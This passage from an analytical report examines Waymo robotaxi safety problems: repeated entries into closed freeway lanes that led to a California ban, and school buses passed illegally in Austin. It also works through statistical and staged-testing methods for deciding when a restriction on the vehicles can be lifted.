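| 19 November | Waymo files the closed-lane recall and a separate one on hand signals |
| 20 November | Waymo announces both recalls |

Some accounts also disagree about the incidents. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the three Burlingame cars entered on separate occasions, and cites a report that the recalls cover 3,871 vehicles. According to the recall documents, all three cars entered on the same day. June's recall covered 3,871 cars, and Rivers's figure of 4,488 is more likely to be right for November.

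Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, but this is weak evidence that entering a closed lane is harmless. Even if 24 percent of entries led to a collision, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 11 entries.

California's order bars Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways. The DMV told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the recurring entries posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and had come after the restrictions and corrections Waymo made in May. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin as areas where the cars had used freeways.

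Rivers reported that, as of 30 November, Waymo had no remedy for the closed-lane problem and its driverless cars were still off the freeways.

The order gave the DMV the decision on when to lift the restriction. In May, Waymo imposed its own restriction and set its own conditions for lifting it, and in June it judged that it could return. Now it must show the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action before its driverless cars can return to California's freeways. Paoletto reports that Waymo must prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. None of these reports includes a numerical threshold, such as how many closures the cars must pass without error. Such a general standard lets the DMV respond to what it learns, but it could also lead to a long argument about whether Waymo has met it.

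The summer return to freeway driving failed at watching, the last step of the sequence. In May, Waymo had restricted freeway driving after seven entries in one day. In the autumn, it responded to eight entries over five weeks with a software update, and imposed the broad restriction only after three more. The update may have included a narrower restriction, such as routing cars away from closures. Still, if Waymo had decided in June that any two entries within a month would take the cars off the freeway, it might have stopped well before November.

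### School buses in Austin

An earlier dispute shows what can happen when a company fixes the design without restricting use. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses, then drove past them.

Waymo traced this to a software release dated 20 August 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on to make room.

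Two design features, each sensible on its own, had combined to create a hazard. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October, it said earlier incidents of the same kind were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

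Waymo decided on 30 October to release a fix outside its normal schedule and installed it between 5 and 17 November. With the fix, the cars would remain stopped for a school bus even if they calculated that they were in the way.

#### The request for a halt

On 20 November, the Austin Independent School District demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Its letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reports 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November to assure the district that updates were in place. The district wanted the halt to last until Waymo had made deeper changes and could guarantee that its cars would obey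 the law.

Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its software fixes were enough. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that Waymo's cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. In the recall report, Waymo said that the behaviour had caused no collisions and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Its Safety Board had also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

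The requested halt would have stopped all of Waymo's service in the city for eight hours and ten minutes a day, including both rush hours. It might also have put more passengers into human-driven cars, which hit pedestrians more often if Peña's comparison holds for Austin. But that comparison averages over all kinds of driving, so it does not show that a Waymo is safe beside a stopped school bus, where a child may step out from behind the bus and leave any car little time to brake.

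The five passes after 5 November are the district's strongest evidence, but they don't clearly show that Waymo's fix failed. Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November, so some of those cars may have been running the old software. The slow rollout is a weaker defense of Waymo's assurance, which the company gave on the first day of installation.

Later incidents are harder to explain that way. According to Techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*, the district reported another on 1 December, two weeks after every affected car had the update. The NTSB investigated more incidents in the new year.

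#### What the NTSB found

The NTSB's preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describe an incident in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus was picking up students on a five-lane street. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger cars then drove past the bus on the bus's side of the road.

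A Waymo sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed the bus, the agent replied "No". The Waymo drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers. Nobody crashed, and the NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause.

The November fix was for software that made the car drive off to avoid blocking the bus. In January, the car stopped correctly, but a remote agent gave it the wrong answer. Waymo could have fixed the earlier fault and still had this incident, because the decision now depended on a person following procedure. The incident happened during the hours the district had asked Waymo to avoid, so a halt would have prevented it, even though nobody in November had identified remote agent error as a possible cause.

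A safer design would require more than one remote agent's answer before the car could proceed. The software could keep the car stopped until its cameras detected that the bus's stop arms had folded in, or until a second agent had checked the video. Either rule would sometimes leave a car waiting behind a parked bus, but that is a smaller problem than passing a bus that is loading children.

#### The fix under review

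In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the review covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March.

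Neither statement gives a rate. The known incidents before the fix span about eight weeks, while the period after it covers almost a year. If there were 20 incidents in those eight weeks and 30 in the 35 school weeks that followed, most would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by about two-thirds. Waymo's figure may overstate the improvement, because March to November includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and because a car can pass a bus illegally without anyone issuing a citation.

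The incidents show that the fix did not end the problem. Given what both sides knew in November 2025, the district's case for a temporary restriction was stronger than Waymo's case against it. A child could have been killed, the dangerous hours were easy to identify, and Waymo had not yet shown that its fix worked. A narrower restriction might have been enough, such as keeping Waymo's cars off streets with a scheduled bus stop when the bus was due. Waymo restricted its cars by time and place in a similar way within a day of the San Antonio flood.

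### How long without an entry is long enough?

The closed-lane counts allow a rough estimate of how much evidence Waymo would need before it could lift a restriction with confidence. There were 11 entries in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, or 0.275 a day. Suppose Waymo wants to show that new software has cut this rate to a tenth, or 0.0275 a day.

If entries happen independently at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of none in *T* days is

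*e*^(−*λT*)

Waymo needs a period so long that a fleet with a rate of 0.0275 would get through it without an entry only 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

*T* = 3.00/0.0275 ≈ 109 days

This is the same reasoning an auditor uses to decide how many trips to check for breaches of a curfew, with days in place of trips. The required time depends heavily on how large an improvement Waymo wants to show:

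| Improvement to show, with 95% confidence | Days needed with no entries | Days needed if one entry occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Any reduction at all | 11 | 17 |
| Half the former rate | 22 | 35 |
| A tenth | 109 | 173 |
| A hundredth | 1,089 | 1,725 |

Two weeks without an entry would therefore be enough to show that the software had helped, but not that it had solved the problem. The three entries on 9 November show that the update of 6 November did not prevent every entry, but three days is too short to tell whether it made them rarer. At the earlier rate of eight in 37 days, the chance of at least one entry in any three days was about 48 percent. The three entries also happened in one closure, so they are closer to one event than to three.

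#### Exposure

The 109-day estimate holds only if the cars meet as many closed lanes each day as they did in October. If Waymo returned with a tenth of its former freeway driving, it would need about 1,090 days. Miles are only a rough substitute for closures, since a thousand miles on open freeway can provide no evidence of how a car handles cones. Waymo should count the closures its cars pass and compare entries per closure before and after the change.

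The November recall counts entries from 1 October, 98 days after freeway driving began to resume. The cars returned gradually over the summer, so those 98 days may have given them only as much exposure as far fewer days in October. If there really were no entries in that time, Waymo might easily have overlooked this and taken the 98 days as proof that June's software worked.

#### Clusters

Entries also tend to come in groups, because several cars reach the same badly marked closure in one evening. Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May and five on 19 April. If the three entries near Burlingame count as one event, the autumn total falls from 11 to nine, and the time needed rises to 133 days. If the other eight entries also came from only four closures, the total falls to five events, and Waymo would need 240 days.

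Fewer events mean a longer wait because, as with breaches of the curfew, lower rates take more evidence to rule out.

The starting rate is uncertain too. Eleven events in 40 days give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.49 events a day for the true rate. Showing a tenfold fall would take about 218 days if the true rate is at the low end of that range, and about 61 days if it is at the high end.

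#### Good software that fails the test

A rule that requires 109 days without an entry is also hard to pass. Software that cut entries to exactly a tenth of their previous rate would have only a 5 percent chance of passing, and software that cut them to a hundredth would have a 74 percent chance.

Waymo and the DMV could avoid some of these failures by agreeing in advance on a longer period that allows one or two entries. They should not extend the period after an entry has caused a failure, just as an auditor should not keep adding trips until a bad fleet passes.

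### Getting evidence without lifting the ban

During a full ban on freeway driving, no Waymo car enters a closed freeway lane, whatever software it has. Even a year without such incidents would therefore be no evidence that the software had improved, so Waymo needs other evidence to decide when to lift the ban.

Simulation is the safest and fastest way to test new software before lifting a restriction. Waymo's filings and the reports on them list 24 cases in 2026 of a car entering an area it should have stayed out of. Engineers can run the new software on the recorded data from each case to see whether the car would now stay out. They can then change the scene by moving the cones, dimming the lights or adding a lorry that hides a sign.

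Simulation is limited because engineers can only vary what they have thought of. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how Waymo generated artificial scenarios in this way and worked out protocols with the California Highway Patrol before it opened freeways to the public in 2025. Waymo took preparation seriously, but its cars later drove between cones, and one tried to pass a Highway Patrol traffic break. Engineers therefore have good reason to begin road tests after a system passes a simulation, but they should not skip those tests.

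Supervised driving also tests the car on real lane closures. California's order covers driverless operation and testing, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026), but Waymo plans to continue tests with a trained specialist in the car. If the car heads for a closed lane, the specialist takes over, and Waymo can count the takeover as a case where the car would have entered the lane.

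Test drivers can also seek out closures, which gathers evidence faster than ordinary rides. Suppose the old software entered one closure in every 1,000 it passed. To show a tenfold improvement, the new software must pass about 30,000 closures without a takeover. Fifty cars passing 20 closures a night would finish in 30 nights. Repeated passes of the same closure provide less evidence than passes of different ones, so the cars would have to keep moving to new sites.

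A cautious specialist may take over when the software was about to steer away, which makes the software look worse than it is. Engineers can account for this by simulating what the car would have done without the takeover. An inattentive specialist may react too late, as Uber's test operator did in Tempe. To guard against this, engineers need attention checks like those Uber introduced only after that crash.

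#### A staged return

Even good results from supervised tests leave some uncertainty, because a large fleet encounters situations that a small one does not. Paoletto reports that Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company offered public rides there. Lifting a restriction in stages limits the damage if the tests missed something.

Suppose Waymo went back to the freeways in three stages of 30 days each, and that the number of closures its cars met grew in proportion to their driving:

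| Share of former freeway driving | Expected entries if the software is no better | Expected entries if it is ten times better | Chance of at least one entry if it is no better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 | 56% |
| 30% | 2.5 | 0.25 | 92% |
| 100% | 8.3 | 0.8 | Over 99.9% |

If the software had not improved, a full return would lead to about eight entries in the first month, while the smallest stage would lead to about one. The smallest stage would also have a 44 percent chance of missing the problem, so a month without entries at that stage is a reason for moving to the next one, but not for being less cautious.

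Three quiet stages would provide exposure equivalent to 42 days at full scale, enough to show that the rate had fallen to about a quarter of its former level. To show a tenfold fall, Waymo would need another 67 quiet days at full scale, or 157 calendar days in all.

The order of the stages also matters. If Waymo started with the safest trips, those in daytime on freeways with no planned roadworks, the cars would meet hardly any closures, and a month without entries would provide almost no evidence about the hazard behind the ban. This stage could still reveal other faults, but its days should not count towards the 109.

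Each stage also needs a rule for going back. In the 10 percent stage, unimproved software is about seven times as likely to have an entry as software that is ten times better, so one entry should be enough to stop the return. At full scale, even software that is ten times better has a 56 percent chance of at least one entry in a month. Stopping at three entries would halt the improved software about 5 percent of the time and the unimproved software about 99 percent of the time.

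A regulator could reasonably choose a stricter rule. One entry into a closed lane during full-scale operation is weak statistical evidence that the software has failed, but people in closed lanes bear the risk while Waymo waits for a second and third entry.
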